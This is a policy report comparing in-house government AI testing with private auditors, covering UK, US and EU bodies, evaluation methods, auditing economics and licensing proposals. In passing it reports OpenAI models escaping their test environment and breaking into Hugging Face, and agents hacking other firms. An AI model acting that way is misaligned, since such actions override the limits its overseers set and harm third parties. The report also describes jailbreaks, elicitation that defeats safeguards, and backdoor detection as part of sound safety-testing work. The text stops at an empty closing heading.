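# Should governments maintain public AI capacity for safety testing and emergencies?

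## What public AI capacity is and what governments have now

Public AI capacity is the staff, computing power, access rights and research skill that a government controls and can use to test AI systems and respond when one does damage. A few governments have been building this capacity since 2023 and have to decide how much to keep. The decision mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies develop. A government can examine these models with its own staff, rely on what the developers report, or hire private testers, which are companies and non-profits independent of both government and the developer that evaluate or audit AI systems.

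This report compares public AI capacity with public health laboratories because both involve routine testing in quiet years and far more testing at short notice in an emergency. Public health laboratories detect, confirm and track disease across a population rather than treat individual patients. Several governments have sold these laboratories, broken them up or moved their work to contractors, so there is also a record of what followed.

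### Four functions

The work divides into evaluation, compute, research and emergency response. A government need not obtain all four in the same way.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A typical evaluation checks whether a model about to go on sale would help someone with no laboratory training make a chemical weapon. Government scientists can run the test themselves or buy parts of it from companies. In October 2026, for example, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test tasks for chemistry risks that came out of a partnership with the US government's testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Two states can also pool their testers, as the British and American institutes began to do in 2024. Or officials can do no testing and only read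 the safety report that the developer publishes.

Compute means the specialised chips and running time needed to train, run or test AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) needed compute to measure the hacking skills of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough chips can run them. AISI found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It has priority access to Britain's public supercomputers for such work. A government without a supercomputer can rent time from a cloud company or share one with its neighbours, as European states already do for science. The developer of a closed model usually supplies the compute for testing, because the model stays on the company's servers and testers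 send their questions over the internet.

Public AI capacity includes research because many of the methods testers need do not exist yet. For example, it is still unclear how well cheap automated tests predict the results of slow, expensive ones, and when they would miss a danger. A government can assign its own scientists to this research, pay universities to do it, divide it with allied institutes, or wait for developers to publish their own methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does some of its work in house and some with outside organisations. In November 2026 it asked for comments on an in-house draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how to measure "uplift", the difference that AI assistance makes to what people can do. It has also set up AI centres with MITRE, a non-profit that runs federally funded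 research centres.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In an emergency like this, someone has to establish what the models did, whether anything is still running, and whom to warn. That could be a government team on call, a security firm on retainer, a joint team of several states, or the developer. In this case, the European Union depended on the developer. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

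### How an evaluation before release runs

AISI wrote in a 2024 post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, that most of its testing work comes before the testers see the model.

To test whether a new model could break into a company's network without human help, testers first write a risk model, which describes how that capability could lead to harm. It covers who the attacker is, what that person already knows, and which step AI would make easier. The testers base the tasks on this risk model. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, for example, the prompts have to read as though an inexperienced person wrote them. The team then writes down its methods, its scoring rules and a draft of the final report, and reviewers approve all of it in advance. AISI calls this preregistration. It helps prevent the team from changing its standards later, but its main purpose is to save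 time, since the model may be released within days of the team getting access. Only the final prompts and tool settings are left undecided, because those depend on the model.

The team also needs baselines, so it gives the tasks to people (experts or novices, depending on the risk) and to models already on the market. A score of 40% means little without knowing how a human professional or last year's best model would score.

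The developer then gives AISI access to the model. AISI asks for both the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It wants both because a model that refuses to write an attack and a model that can't write one may look the same from the outside. AISI also wants to be able to switch off the safeguards and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Talking to the company's own testers also helps, since they know which techniques bring out the model's abilities.

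The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to get the best performance they can from the model. They reword prompts, change settings, try to defeat the safeguards, and build software around the model that gives it tools and lets it retry after errors. They tune these methods on one set of tasks and measure performance on another, because using the same tasks for both would inflate the score.

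In 2024 AISI described three tiers of testing, which it called a work in progress. The first and lightest is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If it finds a relevant jump in ability, a second tier of one to two weeks adds hand-built methods for drawing out the model's abilities, new attack strategies and some probing by specialists. A large jump or a worrying finding leads to a third tier, which lasts several weeks and includes full expert red-teaming (specialists playing the adversary). It sometimes also includes an uplift study, which compares how well people do a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

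The network example is easy to score. Testers hide a piece of text, called a "flag", inside a target computer and check whether the model finds it. Open-ended answers take more care to score. A second AI model grades them against an expert's marking scheme, and the team compares its grades with those of human experts. The institute then reports to the developer before release, so that the company can still fix a safeguard. AISI did not treat a good result as certifying that a system is safe, because it thought the science was too new to give confident assurance.

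How much of this testers can do depends on how long they have. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) noted that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. They argue that testers with three weeks or less can find the obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

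### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

What testers can learn also depends on how far into the model they can see. Charnock and colleagues sort the options into three kinds.

With black-box access, testers send inputs and read outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Access to a helpful-only model with its filters off still counts as black-box here if testers cannot inspect the model's internals. Black-box testing can find many dangerous abilities and many jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards, but it is poor at finding rare behaviours. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers.

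Grey-box access adds some tools or a partial view of the model's internal workings. Testers may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word or word fragment. From these they can calculate the chance of a given dangerous answer directly, without waiting for it to appear. Testers may also be able to fine-tune the model on their own data, which can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. This kind of testing matters most where customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

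White-box access lets testers see a model's activations (the numbers passing through the network as it runs) and gradients (how the output would change if those numbers or the parameters changed), and retrain the model however they choose. They can look for internal signs of lying, or change the model's state partway through a run and observe the effect. Such experiments have uncovered harmful capabilities that questioning alone missed.

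Each deeper level of access to a model increases the developer's security risk. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and activations and gradients may help a thief reconstruct parts of it. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the parameters on their own servers and having testers work through a controlled interface or on company premises. Access to documents, which is separate from access to the model, also helps testers interpret results. For example, a tester who has seen the developer's standing instructions to the model can tell whether it failed to answer because of those instructions or because it lacked the ability.

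Open-weight models are the exception to all this, because anyone who downloads one has white-box access and needs nobody's permission.

### The bodies that exist in December 2026

AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its mandate is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading systems before and after launch, advises policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and researches subjects such as cyber misuse, safeguards, and the control of systems that may not behave as intended. It isn't a regulator, and its access to unreleased models depends on the companies' consent.

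The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence of any kind. The centre is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour, and in 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome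 and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

CAISI works with American developers through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. The centre's place in government is not fully settled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science and cyber advisers. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two former officials who said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The head of NIST is the centre's acting director.

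Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which is under its economy ministry. Canada followed in November 2024 with an institute in its industry ministry that divides research between the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity. At first, both institutes worked on research, guidance and testing methods and had no power to require developers to hand over models.

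The European AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has legal powers. Its tasks include developing ways to evaluate general-purpose models, deciding which of them pose systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm) and investigating breaches of the AI Act, according to the Commission's page *European AI Office*. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, which Marcelin (2026) calls a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the work, and employees of AI companies can report violations through a confidential channel.

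Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model only to check compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the expert panel. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission may then request access to the model and appoint outside experts to do the testing.

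*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows the Commission to ask for source code, model weights (the trained parameters), the machines that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging so that it doesn't see how the testers work. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must take into account any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

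If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the developer take measures to reduce it. Under *Article 93*, it can also request that the developer restrict the model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures that keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open, if there is a risk of serious damage and a breach appears likely on first examination. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing the Commission access to a model. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

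The Act leaves gaps. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The scope of that exclusion matters a lot for testing before release, and it may soon become clearer. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked other firms, and that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers what happened. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing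 the companies' replies and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

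## The case for testing and research inside government

People who want governments to test AI themselves disagree about how much governments should do. Some would settle for a small team that looks for weapons risks, others want a national centre with its own secure computers, and the head of one AI company wants the government to be able to block a model before training starts. Their main reasons for wanting government testing are that some tests need secret information, that a tester working for a client may not disclose what it finds, and that a government without experts can't judge what it buys.

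### Secrets, clients and informed buyers

Only people with access to classified data can test whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, because the tester has to write questions about real designs and recognise correct answers. Partly for this reason, the Federation of American Scientists wanted the US government to have highly secure computers for testing in its mid-2025 policy memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. Foreign spies would want the test data as well as the model. The results can be just as sensitive. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Public vs Private Bodies* that a test which finds a serious flaw in a capable model may also show people how to misuse it.

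This argument shows that a government must control the information. It doesn't quite show that government employees must run the tests, since private companies build most American weapons with staff who hold security clearances. Stein and colleagues themselves suggest clearances for anyone who does grey-box or white-box tests of highly capable models. Even then, an official who understands the tests has to decide whom to clear and what to show them.

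A private tester depends on its clients for future contracts. Stein and colleagues expect auditors to be lenient if the company under audit chooses them, because they want to be chosen again. The pressure to be lenient is greatest when a finding would delay a major launch. Findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. That did not happen in Walkerton, Ontario, in 2000, when a private laboratory reported contaminated drinking water to its client but not to health officials. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quoted Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, on the need for "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He reasoned that one careless company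 could put the public at risk even if all the others behaved well.

Commercial ties don't always keep people quiet, though. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic shut off access to both. According to Masnick (2026), Amazon had reported the problem even though it is one of Anthropic's biggest investors. That is still an odd way for a government to find out about a dangerous flaw, and officials can't count on the next investor to do the same.

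The third argument is that government needs people who can judge other people's evaluations, because a careful evaluation and a sloppy one can both produce a neat table of scores. They have to know enough to ask whether the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, or whether a low score only means that the model refused to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal AI rules covered the overriding of state laws in far more detail than measurement methods, danger thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Policymakers would have to develop much of the system for assessing models themselves.

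The US government already makes decisions that depend on such judgements. ARI, an American advocacy group, says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration still hadn't published its framework for these decisions in October 2026. Officials who block models should at least be able to test them, though hiring more testers wouldn't make the criteria public.

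### Why a contractor may cut the wrong costs

There is also an economic argument for in-house testing that applies even if the contractor is honest and the government is the client. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) worked out when a government should provide a service with its own employees and when it should hire a company. If a contract could describe everything the government wanted, the choice wouldn't matter, because the same terms would get the same result from either. But real contracts are incomplete, and whoever controls the facility decides whatever the contract leaves open. Economists call this power residual control rights.

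In the model, the person who runs the service can work on cutting costs or improving quality. Cutting costs lowers quality in ways that both sides can see but neither could prove in court. A contractor can cut costs without the government's approval, and keeps all the savings while the government bears all the damage. A contractor who thinks of an improvement has to persuade the government to pay extra for it, and the two sides split the gain.

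A government employee needs permission to cut costs or improve quality, so the government can consider any damage to quality before a cut goes ahead. But employees gain less from their ideas, because the government can use part of an idea and give the job to someone else. Contractors therefore put too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality, while employees put too little into both.

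This could happen in AI testing. A contract can set the number of tasks, the deadline and the format of the report, but it can't easily specify how hard the testers should try to get the best performance out of the model. If a contractor gives that work to two junior staff instead of five experienced ones, the report will look the same, but the model will seem safer than it is.

In this invented example, amounts are in millions of pounds. Spending *e* on effort to cut running costs saves 4√*e*, and spending *i* on effort to improve test methods adds 4√*i* to the value of the tests. Each pound saved also does a fixed amount of damage to quality. The contractor keeps all the savings and half the gain from better methods, so its most profitable choice is *e* = 4 and *i* = 1, whatever the damage. The employee keeps a quarter of the net gain from any idea, because the government can get half of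 the value without the employee and they split the other half equally. The table shows the results in thousands of pounds.

| | Contractor, 25p damage per £1 saved | Employee, 25p damage | Contractor, 75p damage | Employee, 75p damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Savings | 8,000 | 1,500 | 8,000 | 500 |
| Damage to quality | −2,000 | −375 | −6,000 | −375 |
| Gain from better methods | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
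| Cost of effort | −5,000 | −391 | −5,000 | −266 |
| Net value | 5,000 | 2,734 | 1,000 | 1,859 |

If each pound saved causes 25p of damage, the contractor is worth almost twice as much as the employee. At 75p, the employee is the better choice, despite finding only a sixteenth of the savings. The two are about equal at 63p.

Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never destroys more value than it saves, and they acknowledge that this assumption matters. It probably fails for tests of catastrophic risks, because the harm from missing a model that can help make a bioweapon would far exceed the few salaries saved. A government employee who proposed such a cut would not get permission, but a contractor could make it anyway or ask the government to pay it not to.

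The paper's main example was private prisons, which were about 10% cheaper than public ones, mostly because of lower labour costs. Tennessee compared one private prison with two state prisons over 15 months and recorded 214 injuries to prisoners and staff in the private prison, compared with 21 and 51 in the state prisons. The state rated all three highly and thought that differences in reporting might explain the gap, so this is weak evidence that private prisons are less safe.

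A detention centre in New Jersey is a clearer example of the mechanism. The company ESMOR won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified what kinds of workers to hire, but its terms still allowed ESMOR to hire people who had previously guarded warehouses. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also broken the contract by skimping on training, and the immigration service had not done what it could to enforce the terms. The failure was therefore partly the government's, which supports the argument that a buyer needs enough expertise and determination to check what it is getting.

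### When the economic argument fails

The argument for using government employees is weak when cutting costs does little harm. Hart and colleagues give the example of rubbish collection, since a cheaper crew still empties the bins. The argument is also weak when the buyer can write quality into the contract. Governments buy weapons from private companies because they can require a weapon to meet a performance standard, and because better designs matter a great deal. Competition also strengthens the case for contractors if the people who use a service can judge its quality and switch providers.

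Some AI testing fits these exceptions. Running a fixed set of questions through a model and counting the correct answers is a bit like rubbish collection, and a government can check the work by repeating part of it. The hard tests fit less well. Cutting corners on them could do great damage, which favours employees, but testers also need to keep inventing methods, which favours contractors. In the example above, with damage of 75p, the contractor again does as well as the employee if effort on better methods yields about 30% more than assumed. Hart and colleagues found the same tension in schools, where their results gave no clear answer. They hoped that parents' choice of school would help, but the public can't choose between bioweapons tests in the same way.

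Giving government scientists a bigger share in the success of their ideas would help the public side. If the government could not replace the employee at all, the net value of in-house work in the 75p case would rise from £1.9 million to £3.2 million. In practice, a bigger share probably means credit, promotion and decent pay for people who improve the tests.

Foreign policy is a closer analogy for emergencies. A government can't write a contract for its diplomacy because it doesn't know what it will want next year, and a contractor could charge heavily for each change of plan. A government would have the same problem if its only AI testers were contracted to measure chemistry risks and a model started breaking into computer networks.

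The model also assumes that the government acts in the public interest. When Hart and colleagues dropped that assumption, the result depended on how politicians misbehaved. Corrupt politicians privatise too much because a long contract is worth a larger bribe, while those who reward their supporters with jobs keep too much in house.

### Who does the auditing in other risky industries

Stein and colleagues studied nine existing auditing regimes, eight of them American. The American regimes were airworthiness checks, approval of medical software, authorisation of radio devices, audits of company accounts, monitoring of the risks of financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, in the power grid and among government contractors. The ninth was the EU's system for auditing large online platforms.

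An audit involves developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and who does each varies by industry. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

To explain the difference, Stein and colleagues measured what they call criticality. It combines four things:

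- how uncertain the risks are, which they estimated from the length of the relevant technical standards and the share still in draft
- how much harm could fall on outsiders, from official risk registers
- how costly it is to verify a company's claims, from how invasive the tests have to be
- how sensitive the information is, from the way governments classify documents

They scored each as low, medium or high. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation ranked near the top, and accounting and radio devices near the bottom.

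From this they derived a three-step procedure for deciding who should audit. The government first asks how critical the audit is. If it is critical, a public body should do the audit or appoint the auditor. The government then asks who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access for the job. A large volume of routine audits with little sensitive information favours private firms. Finally, the government chooses the type of auditor whose strengths match those answers.

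Applied to AI, the procedure divides the work between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies would take a direct part in tests for critical risks when those tests need grey-box or white-box access or involve sensitive information. They could work in joint teams with outside experts and senior people from the developer. Private firms would audit how a developer manages risk and protects its systems, and could also run black-box benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The government would supervise these firms, for example by accrediting them.

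Another argument is that a government should do more of the testing itself while the methods are new, and hand tasks over as they become routine. In aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and several of the other industries, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information. They then wrote more standardised rules, and private auditors gradually took over some of the work. Companies that learn the most about a risk don't always share what they know, as with oil companies' research on climate change. The argument seems right for AI, where testers are still working out how to run some of the most important tests.

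As Stein and colleagues acknowledge, their study describes who audits but doesn't measure whether the audits work, which is a large limitation. They assume that a regime works well when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry's risks. Governments may have taken over aviation safety because that works best, or because of the politics after a crash decades ago, and the study can't show which. With nine cases, it also can't show that criticality causes public involvement.

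The scores for AI are very uncertain too. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), accounting averaged 1.43 across all the conditions in the study, and nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66. Stein and colleagues put advanced AI anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Someone who expects AI to be about as risky as financial products can use the same procedure to justify leaving most of the testing to private firms.

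### How many staff the government would need

Stein and colleagues also estimated that a public body in a jurisdiction like the US would need hundreds of people. They scaled the number of auditing staff in each industry's public body to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. Using aviation's figures, they got 600 to 900 people.

That figure is now two years old. If Anthropic and OpenAI alone earn about $118 billion a year between them, that is 4.7 times as much. The last column of the table applies the same scaling to that sum.

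| Regime | Actual staff | Scaled to $25 billion | Scaled to $118 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 5,900–9,400 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 2,800–4,200 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | under 30 | 250–400 | 1,200–1,900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 470–940 |

The comparison is rough, because it sets two companies' total sales against an estimate for one country's industry. It still shows that revenue is a poor guide to how many testers a government needs. Revenue can grow nearly fivefold because more people pay for the same few models, and those models don't then need five times as many testers. Stein and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the size of the industry doesn't necessarily match the demand for audits.

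The choice of industry affects the estimate even more. The largest estimate comes from the 40-person nuclear cybersecurity team, one of the smallest, because the scaling multiplies its size by 31 to 50. The same scaling reduces the 1,200 people who work on medical devices to 200 at most. Scaling from the regimes for securities, radio devices and accounting would in each case give fewer than 30 people for a $25 billion industry.

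Estimating staff from the testing workload makes more sense. Stein and colleagues assume that up to a dozen auditors may be needed to collect evidence on a single threat. If six developers each released four frontier models a year, and the government tested every model for four threats with 12 people on each threat for a month, the work would take 1,152 person-months, or 96 full-time testers. Researchers, engineers, managers and an emergency team could plausibly bring the total to the low hundreds. These assumptions are only illustrative, but the method ties the estimate to the number of models and threats rather than to the prices companies charge.

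### Ball's limited case

The policy writer Dean Ball made one of the narrower arguments for public testing in early 2025, in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The new Trump administration had suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who made up nearly all of the institute's staff. Ball thought the Biden administration had stretched "AI safety" to cover far too much, but he wanted to keep the institute and give it more money.

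He called measuring catastrophic AI risks "obviously a government function", because protecting people from biological attacks and large cyberattacks is what governments are for. He answered people who dismissed the risks as science fiction by citing the companies' own documents. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had said that its next model might need stronger safeguards. He argued that anyone who thought the danger was imaginary had to explain why both companies were wrong or lying.

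Ball liked that the institute had no regulatory powers, which removed most of his worries about it. He also saw that it could never write tests for every use of AI in the economy. A hospital that wants AI to update patient records, for example, needs to know how reliably the system does that job. Ball wanted the institute to help private organisations build such tests by publishing free tools and guidance, and perhaps by paying for some of the work.

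His argument shows that the government is responsible for understanding these risks, but not that its own employees should run the tests. Governments are also responsible for rubbish collection, and many contract it out. His stronger point is the practical one that the US already had a team with technical talent and agreements with the leading developers, and that replacing it would take a lot of work for no obvious gain.

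### The CAISI+ proposal

A memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, written by a fellow in one of its policy programmes, went much further. It proposed turning the US centre, then called CAISI, into a larger body called CAISI+, which would evaluate frontier models, research how to keep AI systems reliable and under control, and assess emergencies. Its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council, and could put warnings into the President's daily intelligence briefing and call urgent meetings of senior security officials.

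CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff, close to the rough count of testers above. According to the memo, it would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. CAISI had about $10 million a year at the time. The centre would need special hiring rules and higher pay to compete with AI companies for staff.

Most of the difficulty is in securing the computers. For the chips, 128 to 512 high-end processors might be enough, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. But some tests require the government to hold a copy of the model's weights, which a foreign state might try to steal. The memo therefore called for a core facility cut off from outside networks and secure against the most capable states, with less sensitive work going to the Department of Energy's laboratories. It also cited researchers who believed that no existing data centre or AI company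 had reached that level of security, and that reaching it would take new research. The estimate of the setup cost is hard to trust because nobody had built such a facility for AI before.

The memo proposed starting early, because secure buildings take a long time to build, and using existing classified facilities in the meantime. If the secure cluster came too late, CAISI+ could not safely hold model weights and would lose some of its most informative tests.

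The proposal said less about how the government would get the models. It would build on CAISI's voluntary agreements and ask the White House to study whether new legal powers were needed, such as the power to demand evidence after an incident. A government could spend $275 million on a secure facility only for a developer to refuse to put its best model there.

### The powers Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and admit outside evaluators. It would also limit how far AI systems can improve themselves without people involved, and moderate the pace of the whole industry. But he opposed a pause in AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

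Under Amodei's proposal, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to report serious incidents. Stanton quoted Amodei's call for "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license". The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, as well as its training and use inside the company. Amodei wanted a defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. Evaluators embedded in each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.

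Anthropic has started to do some of this voluntarily. It works with embedded evaluators, and after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company gives something up by taking these steps, but it can drop them whenever it likes, and they don't bind its competitors.

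A possible alternative is to give companies a financial reason to test properly by letting people sue developers for the harm they cause. Amodei wants to keep that liability but doesn't think it is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed, because the incentives are misaligned. A company can't fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the risks that most concern supporters of public testing.

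Amodei's "and/or" leaves open who would do the testing. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for each developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, so licensed private testers could do most of the testing under his plan. The government would still need its own experts to exercise the power to block a model. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would challenge the decision, and officials who couldn't explain the test results would have to rely on the hired tester to defend them.

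## The case for private testers under public supervision

Amodei's plan would allow licensed companies to do most of the testing, and some people would make that the norm. The government would decide what AI systems have to achieve, license the testers and check their work, and private bodies would do the testing. The proposals differ mainly in who picks the tester, who pays, who sees the results and what happens to a tester that does bad work.

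### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislators can't turn a goal like "safe" into technical requirements quickly enough, so they leave the details to industry standards bodies. But most of the engineers who write those standards work for the companies that will adopt them, and they don't answer to voters. The standards can also require little of substance. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, a company must set objectives such as fairness, assess its impact and keep logs, but it decides for itself what counts as fair.

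Hadfield and Clark object to private standards in some cases but not all. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, published safety standards for steam boilers, and the goal didn't need a vote because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. Bias in hiring software is different, because people disagree about what fairness requires. Tests for weapons risks are somewhere in between. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help a terrorist make a pathogen, but how much risk to accept for the sake of useful biology research is a political question.

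Their solution is a market in regulation, which works as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as the rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
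3. The law requires every AI company to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The company chooses which one and can switch.
4. The regulator writes rules, monitors the company and penalises violations. It may also build new tools, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions.
5. The government audits the regulators against the outcome.

The AI company chooses and pays the private regulator that tests it. The regulator sees the company's data, and the government sees how well the regulator is doing. To keep its licence, the regulator must continue to show that its approach works. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) already included this condition.

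Supporters expect competition to produce better testing methods, which Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to develop. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, which would spare each government from building everything itself. Clark works at Anthropic, so he is proposing rules for his own industry.

The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient private regulator, and only the threat of losing its licence keeps a regulator strict. That threat is credible for bank fraud, because the government can count the frauds, but it is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose a good regulator keeps the risk of an AI-assisted disaster to 1% a year and a careless one lets it rise to 10%. After five years, the good regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record, but the careless one still has a 59% chance. The government probably couldn't tell them apart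 by their records until after a disaster, so it would have to judge the quality of their tests instead, which requires people who understand them.

Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't always work. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of these markets, assumes a government strong enough to make every developer work with a regulator before deploying advanced AI. It also raises the question of whether start-ups that sell regulation would survive, or whether AI companies would buy them.

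### Verification organisations and a clearinghouse

In early June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which includes a version of licensing. Under the draft, newly licensed verification organisations would audit the developers of large models twice a year. Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?* (2026), a post by a software vendor, calls these organisations the centrepiece of the bill.

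The audits would cover transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. That is closer to checking a company's procedures than to testing its models. A developer might pass even though its model could help someone make a chemical weapon, as long as the developer disclosed the risk.

Airia described the audit specifications as largely undefined and expected the first audits in 18 to 24 months. In most licensing schemes, the company hires and pays the auditor, who reports to both the company and the authority, and the authority can withdraw the licence. If Congress followed that pattern, auditors would have the usual incentive to please their clients. Fathom, which organises a coalition on AI assurance, argues in its *Congressional Briefing* for a marketplace that "rewards rigor", built before a crisis. But a developer about to launch a product wants to pass the audit, and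 will pay for a rigorous one only if a lenient report would be worthless.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) deals with this by taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. It proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit private auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers that opt in would pay fees to fund the system. The clearinghouse could remove auditors that did poor work. As the intermediary between developers and auditors, it could also insist on receiving the results.

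Part of the memo's case for private auditors is that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence, so an agency that did the testing itself might not be neutral. That worry is fair, but it also applies to the clearinghouse, which would be a federal body too. An administration that wanted to help a favoured company could pressure whoever assigns the auditors. The opt-in fee is another weakness, because developers have less reason to join the more they have to hide.

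### The Gujarat experiment

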